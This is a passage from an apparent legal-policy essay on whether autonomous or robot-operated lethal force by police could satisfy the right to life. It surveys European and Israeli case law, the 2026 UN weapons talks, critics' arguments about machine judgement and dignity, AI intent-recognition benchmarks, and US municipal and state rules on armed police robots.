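At a peacetime border or a prison fence, the same profile fails almost completely. Crossing a line threatens nobody's life, and the people who do it include migrants, smugglers and children. The European Court of Human Rights has considered a primitive version of this weapon, which East Germany fitted to its border fence. The devices sprayed metal fragments when someone disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted several former leaders over killings at the border, and three of them complained to the Court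 that their acts had been lawful under East German law. The Court rejected the complaint in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), saying that mines and automatic-fire systems, given their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", had flagrantly infringed fundamental rights in East Germany's own constitution.

*Streletz* was about whether Germany could punish the leaders, and the Court was not reviewing a weapon under Article 2. The manufacturer of a modern sentry gun could also argue that its product is not indiscriminate, since it can tell an adult with a rifle from a child. That would be a real improvement on a tripwire, but the system would still have to determine that this adult was about to hurt someone and that guards could not stop him another way. A boundary is one of the easier places to provide alternatives to shooting, because the state chose the site and has had time to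 build a higher fence, install floodlights and station guards nearby.

### Mixed settings

Human rights law continues to apply during war. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the ban on arbitrary killing still holds in wartime, but that humanitarian law determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. Much of what soldiers do in wartime falls outside hostilities. Soldiers who break up a food riot or arrest a looter are acting as police, and law enforcement rules govern the force they use.

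Both sets of rules often apply during an occupation. An occupying army has to keep public order, so it polices the population under law enforcement rules, but it may also have to fight an organised armed group in the same streets under humanitarian law. At a border where there is no armed conflict, only the law enforcement rules apply, even if soldiers guard it, as they did in *Bişar Ayhan*. The same is true of a raid on suspected terrorists outside an armed conflict, as in *McCann*.

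The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005). In February 2000 a large group of Chechen fighters entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian aircraft dropped 250 and 500 kilogram bombs on it. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave. Russia had not declared martial law or a state of emergency, and it had not derogated from the Convention, which means formally suspending some of its obligations. The Court therefore judged the operation against a "normal legal background", although most people would call it war, and found a violation. It held that using such bombs in a populated area without first evacuating civilians was incompatible with the caution it expected from "a law-enforcement body in a democratic society".

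In *Isayeva*, the Court applied the law enforcement test somewhat loosely to a battle. It accepted that the fighting might justify heavy weapons and objected mainly to the danger to villagers. It did not ask whether troops could have arrested the fighters one by one. A court applying humanitarian law would probably also have condemned the bombing.

In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), by contrast, the Grand Chamber read Article 5 of the Convention to accommodate the powers of detention in the Geneva Conventions. British troops in Iraq had captured Tarek Hassan in April 2003, held him in a camp while they checked whether he was a combatant or a security threat, and then released him. Article 5 lists the permitted reasons for detention, and capture in war is not among them. The United Kingdom had not derogated from it. The Court nevertheless found no violation, by thirteen votes to four.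 It limited this reading to international armed conflicts in which the government asks the Court to take humanitarian law into account.

*Hassan* concerned detention, and treating it as a ruling on lethal force would be a stretch. Still, a government that used an autonomous weapon in a war between states could argue that Article 2 should be read in a similar way. The text offers some support for this, since the Convention's derogation clause makes an exception for deaths from "lawful acts of war". A police force in peacetime could not use this argument.

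In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court took a middle course in a case that the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had brought against the policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The court treated the situation as an international armed conflict and the militants as civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It declined to rule that such killings were always lawful or always unlawful. The army had to have well-verified information about the person's identity and activities, refrain from killing if a less harmful means was available, keep harm to bystanders proportionate, and hold an independent investigation afterwards.

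The court considered arrest, followed by interrogation and trial, to be the less harmful means. It did not require soldiers to attempt an arrest that would put their lives at too much risk, but it thought arrest might be especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area. It derived this rule from the principle of proportionality in Israeli law, so other countries' armies can argue that it does not bind them. The precedent is still awkward for weapon designers, because under it a drone's attack would be unlawful if a nearby patrol could have arrested the target, even if the drone had identified the right man and confirmed that he was taking part in hostilities.

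Anyone who deploys a machine in these settings has to know which set of rules applies before judging whether the machine complies. The answer can depend on whether an armed conflict exists, whether the state has derogated, who controls the area and whether a particular attack is part of the fighting, none of which a camera can detect. Brehm argues that people must keep enough control to work out in time which rules apply and to change the operation if the answer changes. Otherwise, a sentry gun set up lawfully during a war would still be running on the rules of war after the peace, when they no longer applied, because its sensors and software would be the same.

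### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's 128 member states ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW works by consensus, and several states were opposed, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

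The conference instead gave the CCW's group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. This is some progress because the experts must now produce an instrument, but any state that dislikes the result can still block it.

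The experts' drafts have been mostly about war. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December version, requires users to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and mentions neither law enforcement nor human rights law. It also requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), and recommends that states check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. A government lawyer could consider human rights law under those general words, but the text does not require this. The disarmament group Article 36, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), had asked for "including" in place of "in particular" in an earlier draft, so that humanitarian law would not displace other bodies of law, and for states to discuss those other bodies in more depth.

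A ban on targeting people would matter more to policing. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that some observers asked for one in January. According to the ICRC's August paper, the July draft contained no such ban and had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed banning the development and use of any lethal autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence or built around a profile of a person, partly because such weapons might spread from armies to police, where their use "would likely be incompatible" with the human rights rules on force. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks.

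Even a strong protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might not bind the police directly. The convention applies to armed conflicts, and its amended first article excludes riots and other sporadic violence, although states can give a new protocol a wider scope. If they do not, a ban on developing weapons that target people would still make it harder for police to acquire them, because armies would no longer fund the technology.

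## The view that machines lack the judgement the test requires

Some opponents of autonomous police weapons argue that a machine would kill people unlawfully because it could not understand them well enough. The fullest statement of this view is *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. Their 2025 report repeats most of it. Both reports cover the requirements that force be necessary and proportionate, and that lethal force be a last resort.

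### Reading, weighing and talking

Although a robot and a police officer can both see a knife, Human Rights Watch argues that the officer is much better placed to tell what the man holding it means to do. It says this depends on tone of voice, facial expression and body language, whose meaning changes with the setting, and that relating to the man as a fellow human being helps officers read his intentions. The 2025 report adds that a system without emotions "could not predict the emotions or action of others". In the kitchen scenario, necessity depends on reading the man's intentions, since he might have lowered the knife because he was giving up or because his arm was tired.

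On this view, proportionality takes judgement, because an officer considers the person's background, mental state and demands before deciding how little force will do. Both reports quote Heyns, who wrote that robots handle quantitative problems well but have "limited abilities to make the qualitative assessments" that decisions about human life often call for. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) quotes a longer passage in which he lists what these assessments involve, including common sense, a grasp of the larger picture and a sense of where events are heading. Heyns was discussing war, but Amnesty thought his point applied even more strongly to policing. Human Rights Watch also argues that most people are deeply reluctant to kill and that this restrains them. A robot would not feel that reluctance, though the reports accept that it would not shoot out of fear or anger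 either.

Lethal force must be a last resort, and proponents of this view argue that officers can avoid it by talking people down, appealing to their reason, emotions and interests. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw "little prospect" of a robot that could do this, and thought that a person would respond better to another human. It also doubted that robots could physically restrain anyone, and a robot that could not would have fewer alternatives to shooting. Amnesty called persuasion and negotiation inherently human skills that nobody could automate.

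This part of the argument assumes that the machine has to do the talking. A human negotiator could speak through the robot's loudspeaker while the software controlled the gun. But the software would still have to interpret the man's behaviour to judge whether the negotiator was making progress.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, describes a "deadly design problem" in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016): how to design a robot's dealings with people when one of its possible actions is to kill them, or whether to rule that action out. He thinks engineers might get a robot to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but that the legal rules on force involve much subtler things. A companion paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, considers people whom police need to treat with special care, such as those who are deaf, mentally ill or having a medical emergency. A policy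 that counted warnings and steps would treat a deaf man who kept walking after a spoken warning as if he had refused to obey it. Asaro asked robotics researchers to stop designing robots that use violence against people.

### A machine changes the threat it measures

People may also behave differently in front of a robot. Human Rights Watch points out that someone might not know how to act, or might show fear or anxiety that the machine misclassifies as a threat. The robot's presence would therefore cause some of the behaviour the policy has to assess. The man in the kitchen might swing the knife at the robot to drive it back, and the camera would record a blade moving fast near the hostage. If he lowered the knife, he also could not easily tell whether the robot had detected it, whereas an officer could say "good, now put it down".

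Using a robot could also weaken the case for lethal force. Yana Welinder, in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society about the Dallas standoff, argued that police robots may make some threats less immediate, because no officer's life is at stake. In *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, an article listed by the same centre, Asaro says that officers who use lethal force almost always claim self-defence, and that a robot has no right to self-defence. He means this as an objection to arming robots, but it is also a reason to send one in, since a robot doesn't have to fight back when a man swings a knife at it.

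Experiments have not settled which effect is larger. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reviews studies with conflicting results on whether people obey robots. In one study, people obeyed a robot security guard more when it seemed more human, but in several others a human-like appearance made no difference. In another study, people protested more about a tedious task when a robot was in charge than when a person was.

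McClurg also ran an experiment in which 150 men from a university played a school shooter for five minutes in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. They shot an average of 35.2 simulated people with no robot present, 32.1 when robots predicted their path and got in front of them, and 29.2 when the robots also used a siren and flashing lights. Adding smoke reduced the average to 18.8, 46.6% lower than with no robot. So a machine can change an attacker's behaviour a great deal, but most of the effect came from blocking the shooter's view. The robots did not try to calm anyone, and volunteers shooting at computer figures are probably a poor guide to how a desperate man would react.

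### How well machines read people now

The reports make two claims, and tests of existing systems can settle only the first. In 2025 Human Rights Watch wrote that "at least at this point" an autonomous weapon might misjudge whether a threat was real. In the next paragraph it said it was unlikely that anyone could "ever" develop one that interprets people in context as accurately as a human does.

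Recent tests mostly support the first claim. In *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed 17 AI models short clips, most of them of fights, robberies and other aggression, and asked multiple-choice questions about who had done what to whom. The best model answered 47% correctly, compared with 83.5% for human volunteers. On average, the models labelled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. In the kitchen, such an error could mean aiming at the hostage. The researchers also asked four of the stronger models to judge whether behaviour was socially appropriate. On calm clips, most of the four were right only about 60% of the time or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

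Predicting what someone will do next is closer to the legal question of imminence. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) tested this using recordings from a robot that holds out a tray. People and models watched 100 clips and predicted whether a particular person would take something from the tray or put something on it in the next two seconds. The person did so in 25 clips. Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model whose size was known, correctly predicted 21 of the 25 when given the video, but its scores imply that it also flagged 42 of the 75 people who did nothing. The human annotators correctly predicted about as many, with only nine or ten false alarms on average. The models often seemed to rely on little more than whether the person was coming closer.

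A machine that fired based on Qwen's answers would shoot many people for walking towards it. It would also be too slow, because Qwen took about 16 seconds per clip. Much smaller programs that tracked only body posture took milliseconds, but they did worse than people who saw the same posture data.

These results have limitations. Neither team tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the newest closed model in *A3Bench* was GPT-5.1. The human scores come from small groups of volunteers at a screen, who may do better or worse than an armed officer at a real incident. Still, larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones in either study, so the newest systems have not necessarily closed the gap.

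There is less evidence about police judgement itself. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, put 75 questions based on Korean police manuals to versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and found that the answers fell well short of the reference answers, particularly on facts. But the models could not consult the manuals, so the study tested what they remembered about Korean procedure and provides little evidence of whether they could judge a threat.

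No published study seems to have tested whether a machine can talk an armed person down. The nearest work is *DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026), which collected transcripts of 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, averaging about 18 minutes each. The researchers used them to train small language models to play the civilian so that officers could practise. A model that can convincingly imitate a frightened person has learned something about how such people respond, but the researchers did not test a model in the officer's role.

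In 2025 Human Rights Watch still saw "little prospect" of a machine that could mediate a conflict and defuse a standoff as a human could. This looks overconfident, given that chatbots have learned to hold long, fluent conversations since its 2014 report. But the lack of evidence that machines can defuse standoffs still counts against deploying one now, because a government has to prove that lethal force was absolutely necessary, and it could not show that the machine's attempts at persuasion had a real chance of working.

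### Whether any machine could

The claim that no system could ever do these things rests partly on the number of possible situations. In 2014 Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for all of them. That is a good argument against a policy made of hand-written rules. A trained policy does not need a rule for each situation, and police officers also meet situations that nobody prepared them for. The 2025 report argues that training data would limit a trained system too. This is a serious concern about rare cases, but it does not show that a trained system must always be less capable than a human.

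The other main reason for this view is that machines have no feelings. If reading intentions required feelings, AI models should be distinctly worse at judging intentions than at judging physical movement. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found that, across 27 models, those that did well in one category of question tended to do well in all of them. It also tested three models on 50 matched pairs of questions about the same videos, including pairs with one question about movement and one about intention. Scores on the two sides differed by 4 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though 50 pairs are too few to rule out a real difference. The result fits better with a general weakness at understanding video, which engineers may be able to fix, than with a particular barrier to reading human intentions.

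Training aimed at the problem also seems to help. *IntentVLM* (2026) describes a model trained to infer people's intentions from a robot's viewpoint, and it did this more accurately than general video models. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), researchers trained video models on human judgements of which social scenes resemble each other. The models then relied more on how people in a scene relate to one another and less on surface appearance. A machine would need this kind of ability to tell friends boxing for fun from strangers fighting. Neither result comes close to showing that a machine could handle an armed standoff, but both make a fixed limit on machine judgement less likely.

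The law does not seem to require feeling either. A court applying Article 2 would ask what the man was doing, whether anything else could have stopped him, and whether there were good reasons to think he was about to kill. An officer's sympathy may help answer those questions, but an accurate prediction reached some other way would answer them too. Human Rights Watch concedes in both reports that the right to life does not require compassion in particular. It values compassion because compassionate officers are more likely to comply.

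A machine sometimes errs because it lacks information. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical police drone that sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle in an abandoned building and fires a Taser at her. The two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. Empathy might not have prevented the mistake, since such scenes also deceive people. The paper cites the case of a disabled man with a toy gun whom Swedish police shot dead. Knowing that people played airsoft in the building would have helped a drone or an officer.

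A better argument for feeling than the one about prediction is that it can help an officer respond to unfamiliar situations. An officer who has never seen a hostage-taker lower a knife and raise it again can still imagine being him, wanting a way out but afraid of being shot the moment he lets go. A machine would need some other way to cope with a situation unlike those in its training. Reluctance to kill can also protect people when orders are unlawful. Human Rights Watch notes that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, and a ruler with robots would not have to worry about that. A designer could imitate reluctance by setting a very high threshold of evidence for firing, but whoever controls the software could lower it overnight. This is a strong reason to fear such weapons in the hands of an abusive government, but it does not show that a machine could never apply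 the test correctly.

### What would change the assessment

The claim about present systems would fail if a machine matched experienced officers in a fair trial. Both would watch the same encounters and assess, moment by moment, whether the person was about to hurt someone and whether anything short of lethal force might prevent it. The cases would need to include clumsy surrenders, deaf people, people in a mental health crisis and people holding replicas, and critics such as Asaro should choose some of them. Actors would also have to face the robot itself, because recordings cannot show how people react to it. The trial would have to measure how often the robot persuaded them to put down a weapon.

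A single machine that passed would also refute the claim that no machine ever could. If every machine tested failed, the claim would remain open, but it would become more plausible if machines kept failing while AI improved at nearly everything else.

Human Rights Watch would still object to a machine that passed the test. Its 2025 report says autonomous weapons would threaten human dignity even if they made no errors, because dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made as well as on its result.

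## The view that the law requires a human to decide each time

Suppose a robot never made a mistake and would shoot a hostage-taker only if he was about to kill the hostage and nothing less could stop him. Some human rights lawyers would still call the shot unlawful because no person had decided to take it. They believe the right to life covers how the state decides to kill as well as whether the killing was necessary.

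Christof Heyns, whose UN report helped to define the legal test, applied this idea to policing in a 2016 article. He thought the objections to autonomous weapons were stronger for police than for soldiers, because police have a duty to protect the public and their rules on force call for more personal judgement. He argued that the right to life requires a human to deliberate before the state uses a weapon on someone, and that leaving the decision to a machine also threatens the right to dignity. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

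Heyns did not object to automation itself. He wrote that a machine's autonomy can add to a person's own if that person stays in control. A drone that flies itself, for example, lets the operator concentrate on the suspect. But he thought greater control should bring stricter standards of responsibility, so an officer who used force through such a machine would have less excuse for a mistake.

Brehm reached much the same conclusion in 2017, starting from the duty to individuate force. Outside the conduct of hostilities, Brehm argues, people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" in every use of force. In combat, Brehm would accept control over each attack, which may involve many shots. People would also have to stay involved closely enough to explain why the software decided as it did in the particular case. A supervisor who oversaw twenty robots and stepped in only when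 an alarm sounded would probably not meet that standard.

Brehm acknowledged that no rule of international law at the time specifically prohibited or restricted autonomy in weapons. Like Heyns, Brehm inferred the requirement from general rights, so the case for it depends on how strong that inference is.

### Arguments from dignity

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) distinguish several meanings of dignity in *Programmed to Obey*, a law review article about war. Some writers argue that a machine cannot grasp the value of the life it takes, so it treats its target as a thing. Heyns described this from the target's side, writing that a person facing an autonomous weapon "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to anyone's humanity, even in vain. Asaro's argument is about institutions. He holds that justice depends on human reasoning and that nobody can delegate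 it to an automated process.

People do make decisions about an autonomous weapon, which is a problem for both arguments. They write or train its policy and deploy it, and they may think about hostage-takers for months, while an officer has seconds. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that the moral difference between these decisions and a soldier's on the battlefield is unclear. One difference is that developers decide about a type of situation, never about a particular person. It is hard to say how much that matters if the policy responds to everything that person does.

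Human shooters do not always give people a chance to plead either. The man in the kitchen cannot appeal to a police sniper across the street, but he could appeal to a negotiator, who might persuade the sniper's commander to wait. If a robot replaced the sniper, appealing to the negotiator would help only if the negotiator could stop the robot from firing, and then a person would have some control.

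In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects. Shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers would not treat them that way, because the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices. By that reasoning, a robot could respect the man's dignity if its decision depended on his conduct and he could save himself by putting the knife down. But the court assumed that a minister would give the order and did not consider what would follow if nobody did.

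### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, and soldiers sometimes choose not to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon that fired whenever the rules allowed would have shot him. An army of such weapons might always use all the force the law permits.

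Shany and Shereshevsky's argument depends on a person still being able to decide not to fire, for any reason or none, and on both the shooter and the target knowing that the outcome is open. Critics of appeals to compassion often reply that anger and cruelty also affect what soldiers do, but this argument does not assume that soldiers are kind.

The argument from mercy is much weaker in policing. Orwell's man threatened nobody at that moment, so a police officer could not lawfully have shot him. Absolute necessity already rules out most of the killings that mercy would prevent in a war. It still allows killing in cases like the kitchen, when only a bullet will save the hostage. An officer who held fire then would risk the hostage's life, which human rights law obliges the state to take reasonable steps to protect. There is more room for mercy when only the officer is in danger, since an officer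 may accept some risk to avoid shooting a suicidal teenager with a knife. But a robot that goes in alone has no life to lose, so the law would probably require it to hold fire in that case anyway.

An open outcome also probably has no value in itself. A programmer could give a policy a random one-in-ten chance of holding fire, and hardly anyone would think that this restored the target's dignity. The value must lie in a person making the choice. But people do not show mercy evenly, and officers may feel it more readily for suspects who remind them of themselves. Such uneven mercy could itself make some killings arbitrary, which is a problem for an argument based on a treaty that forbids arbitrary killing.

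Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced death and suffering, that could outweigh the loss of human choice, although they would set a high bar. They also concede that their argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes spared people who could lawfully be killed. But they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and they point out that even then the weapon would be following a program. So a government with a good enough machine could in principle overcome their version of the view.

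### What the Human Rights Committee wrote

Shany and Heyns both sat on the Human Rights Committee when it adopted General Comment 36, its commentary on the right to life. In paragraph 65, the committee wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise "difficult legal and ethical questions", including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, "unless it has been established" that using them complies with the right to life and the rest of international law.

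The word "unless" allows a state to go ahead if it can show that its weapon complies, and the paragraph does not say that only a human decision would achieve this. Shany and Shereshevsky do not read it as implying that a weapon lacking human judgement can never comply, though a determined reader could argue that it does. They write that the committee identified questions without answering them, and that it recommended assessing the weapons' effect on human rights without deciding the result beforehand. Shany helped to adopt the text and favours a requirement of human control, so this reading is good evidence that the text does not contain one.

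In 2020 the committee adopted General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly, which Heyns had led in drafting. The comment states that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention, and it makes no exception for weapons that have passed a test.

Supporters of requiring a human decision can argue that human intervention matters as much in a kitchen as in a crowd, so the ban must reflect a general principle. But the committee may have had reasons specific to protests. Shots into a crowd endanger many people who are exercising a right, and fear of armed robots might deter others from attending. The committee was clearly able to write an absolute ban, and it did not extend this one to the rest of police work. The kitchen robot therefore still comes under the "unless" in General Comment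 36. Neither commentary binds states as the Covenant does, although courts and governments often give them considerable weight.

The ban had a predecessor in a 2016 joint report on managing assemblies by Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly. They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control", and they urged the greatest caution with remotely controlled force. In 2015, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had said in its commentary on the right to life that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control, but that passage was about armed conflict.

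Heyns also helped to write the African commentary, so the view has less independent support than one might infer from the number of documents. Other members of both bodies did have to agree to these texts, and Heyns's role in promoting the view does not make it wrong.

No later UN statement appears to have extended the ban to policing in general. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president called on states to agree on specific limits on autonomous weapons, and expert talks since then have been mostly about war. The call for new rules also suggests that existing ones are not clear enough.

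### Is there a right to a human decision?

Neither of the two main treaties specifies who must decide, so those who think the law requires a human decision must derive that requirement from the Covenant's ban on arbitrary killing or from the words "absolutely necessary" in the European Convention.

The word "arbitrarily" is the most promising basis for this view. The Human Rights Committee treats a lack of due process as one sign that a killing is arbitrary, and due process might include having a person consider the case. The European Court's honest belief rule also assumes that somebody held the belief. But judges developed that rule when only people could decide to shoot, so the assumption is weak evidence that the law requires a human to decide.

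The European Court criticised East Germany's border devices because their effect was both automatic and indiscriminate. It has not had to consider a weapon that was automatic but fired only when it should, so its criticism does not settle whether the law requires a human to decide each time.

Lawmakers have sometimes protected the interest in a human decision, but with exceptions. A 2016 European Union directive on police data prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention. That right would not help a person if the intervention came after a fatal shot.

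The right to life clearly protects people against unnecessary killing, but it is only arguable that it also protects them against a necessary killing that no person chose. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves write that it is uncertain whether human rights law imposes a duty of human control. A court could still recognise such a duty. The European Court already reads a duty of careful planning into Article 2, which does not mention planning. If a case came soon, though, the judges might not need to decide whether the duty exists, because no government could yet show that its machine met the ordinary test of absolute necessity.

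### A person at the controls

A requirement that a person decide each time would still allow police to arm robots, as long as an officer chose when to fire. Dallas police used a robot this way in July 2016. According to Har and Lauer, police killed a sniper in a standoff after he had killed five officers and injured nine other people. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, says police improvised the weapon from a wheeled bomb-squad robot and explosives. The police chief, David Brown, said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger.

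Article 2 would have required more than a human decision. A court would ask whether the sniper was about to harm anyone when the bomb went off, whether police could have waited, and why the robot carried explosives instead of something less deadly. He had just killed five people, so the answers might well favour the police. But because the officers had time to rig the bomb, they would have had trouble claiming the latitude that judges give to split-second reactions.

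In 2022 San Francisco tried to write a rule for such emergencies, after a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for it. Under the draft policy that EFF (2022) quoted, police could use a robot to kill when the risk to life "is imminent and outweighs any other force option available". This is looser than a last-resort test because it mentions only other kinds of force, so it does not clearly require police to consider waiting or talking. It is also unclear what it means for a risk to outweigh an option. EFF objected that police could also bring armed robots to every arrest and every search under a warrant, since the policy restricted firing much more tightly than deployment.

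San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to three to approve limited use of robots armed with explosives, then reversed course the following week. According to Wessling in The Robot Report, a trade publication, they voted unanimously for a temporary ban on lethal robots and sent the question back to committee. EFF describes San Francisco as the first city to bar its police from using robots for deadly force. Police in nearby Oakland had dropped a similar plan within a week that October, after a public outcry. Neither city had proposed a machine that would choose its own targets. Many residents evidently objected to armed police robots even with an officer in charge, so a rule about who decides would not satisfy them.

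The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would go further by making it a crime to manufacture, sell, possess or operate a robot or drone that carries a weapon, including chemical irritants. It covers machines that act on an operator's commands, on sensor data or on both, so having a human decide would be no defence. It would also ban using robots to physically restrain people.

The exceptions for police are narrow. They could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives or, when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, only "for the destruction of property". In the kitchen scenario, officers could have a robot blow open a door, but it could not shoot or spray the man. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported more loosely that police could still use weaponised robots for imminent threats, which would seem to allow another killing like the one in Dallas, but the text of the bill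 would not allow it.

Police would also need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property, except where the law lets officers enter without one, as in some emergencies. Every quarter, each agency would have to report each use of such a robot, including the target and purpose, and the state would publish this information once a year.

A drawback of a ban this broad is that police cannot use a robot with pepper spray as an alternative to a gun. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in 2024. According to the law firm Mintz's note *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), he thought it would prevent some beneficial police uses of robots.

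The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and the bill went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026), a legislation-tracking page, records no action since then. The legislature's formal sessions for the year ended on 31 July, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Mass. Lawmakers Sending Healey A Variety Of High Profile Bills* (2026). There is no sign that the Senate has voted on the bill or that it has become law.

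### How much the operator decides

A human operator satisfies the in-principle objection only by making a real decision. With simple remote control, as in Dallas, the operator presumably does. That is less certain once software recommends when to use force, because people may defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

Shany and Shereshevsky call the extent of this deference an open question and describe studies with mixed results. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave members of the public an identification task. Participants trusted people more than AI when both were highly trained, but the reverse was true when both were poorly trained. Participants more familiar with AI were also more likely to rely on it. In a study of decisions in cyber conflicts, Christopher Whyte found that people relied on AI more willingly when it assisted human intelligence-gathering than when it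 was the only basis for acting. In a study by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security experts were less likely to start military action if an AI had analysed the intelligence than if human analysts had.

Experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024 are closer to a decision to fire, and more worrying. Volunteers identified targets for a simulated drone strike from briefly shown images, and then a robot gave its opinion. The robot's opinions were random, but the volunteers changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed with them.

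Shany and Shereshevsky argue that deference of this kind would not remove human choice. They require only that the operator be formally able to refuse, and they note that the law holds soldiers responsible for their actions even under heavy pressure. Even an operator who approved every recommendation within a second would meet this requirement. Brehm's standard is more demanding because the operator must be able to explain why force was justified against the particular person targeted.

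None of these studies tested police officers with a live camera feed and an armed robot. A police force could run such a test fairly cheaply in training by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how often operators refused to fire.

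## The view that good enough performance would satisfy the law

Police sometimes kill people when they don't need to, which the right to life forbids. Supporters of letting a machine decide argue that if a system caused fewer unnecessary deaths than officers do, a state would uphold that right better by using the system than by continuing to send officers.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Saxon (2016) finds support for this view in case law. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Finogenov* that the duty of planning and control requires authorities to take feasible precautions in choosing their means. Saxon infers that if an autonomous weapon could feasibly reduce the need for lethal force, human rights law "should require the use of the weapon". Critics of these weapons usually rely on the same duty to argue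 against their use.

Saxon did not think such a weapon existed. In 2016 he wrote that machines could not make the value judgements the test involves, so police who used them to kill would break the law. He accepted that later machines might be able to comply, but he still wanted people to keep making some of the decisions, for reasons mostly unrelated to accuracy.

The best-known argument from performance is about war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (around 2013), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do. Because a robot need not protect itself, it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, under a rule of "first-do-no-harm". It might also avoid fitting new information to existing expectations, a habit Arkin links to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner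 in 1988.

Arkin thought robots would come to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. His laboratory had tested only a prototype, in simulation, with a rule-based "governor" meant to block unlawful shots. In a later exchange he limited the proposal to high-intensity war between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers. Schmitt and Thurnher, also writing about war in *Out of the Loop* (2013), opposed a ban partly because it might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians.

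Arkin's point about self-preservation is stronger in policing than in war. A robot that accepts risk on a battlefield protects bystanders, but the enemy soldier remains a lawful target whether or not he endangers it. In police work, accepting risk also protects the suspect, because danger to an officer is often the only lawful reason to shoot him.

### When no officer is in danger

American experts on police force often defend shootings in which an unarmed person moved a hand and the officer thought the person was reaching for a gun. They reason, as Page explains in *Defensive Killing by Police*, that if the officer waits to see what the person pulls from a jacket, it may be too late. Page accepts a rule based on this reasoning during a known violent crime, but finds the case for one extremely weak in other encounters.

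A simple formula shows what changes when a robot goes in alone, although courts do not calculate necessity with one. Let p be the chance that the man is drawing a gun, and q the chance that an innocent person dies if he is drawing one and the police wait to find out. The risk of waiting is p × q. If an officer is standing in front of him, p might be 30% and q 50% (both invented), so the risk is 15%. If only a robot is there, q is zero, so waiting endangers no innocent life even if the man is certainly drawing a gun.

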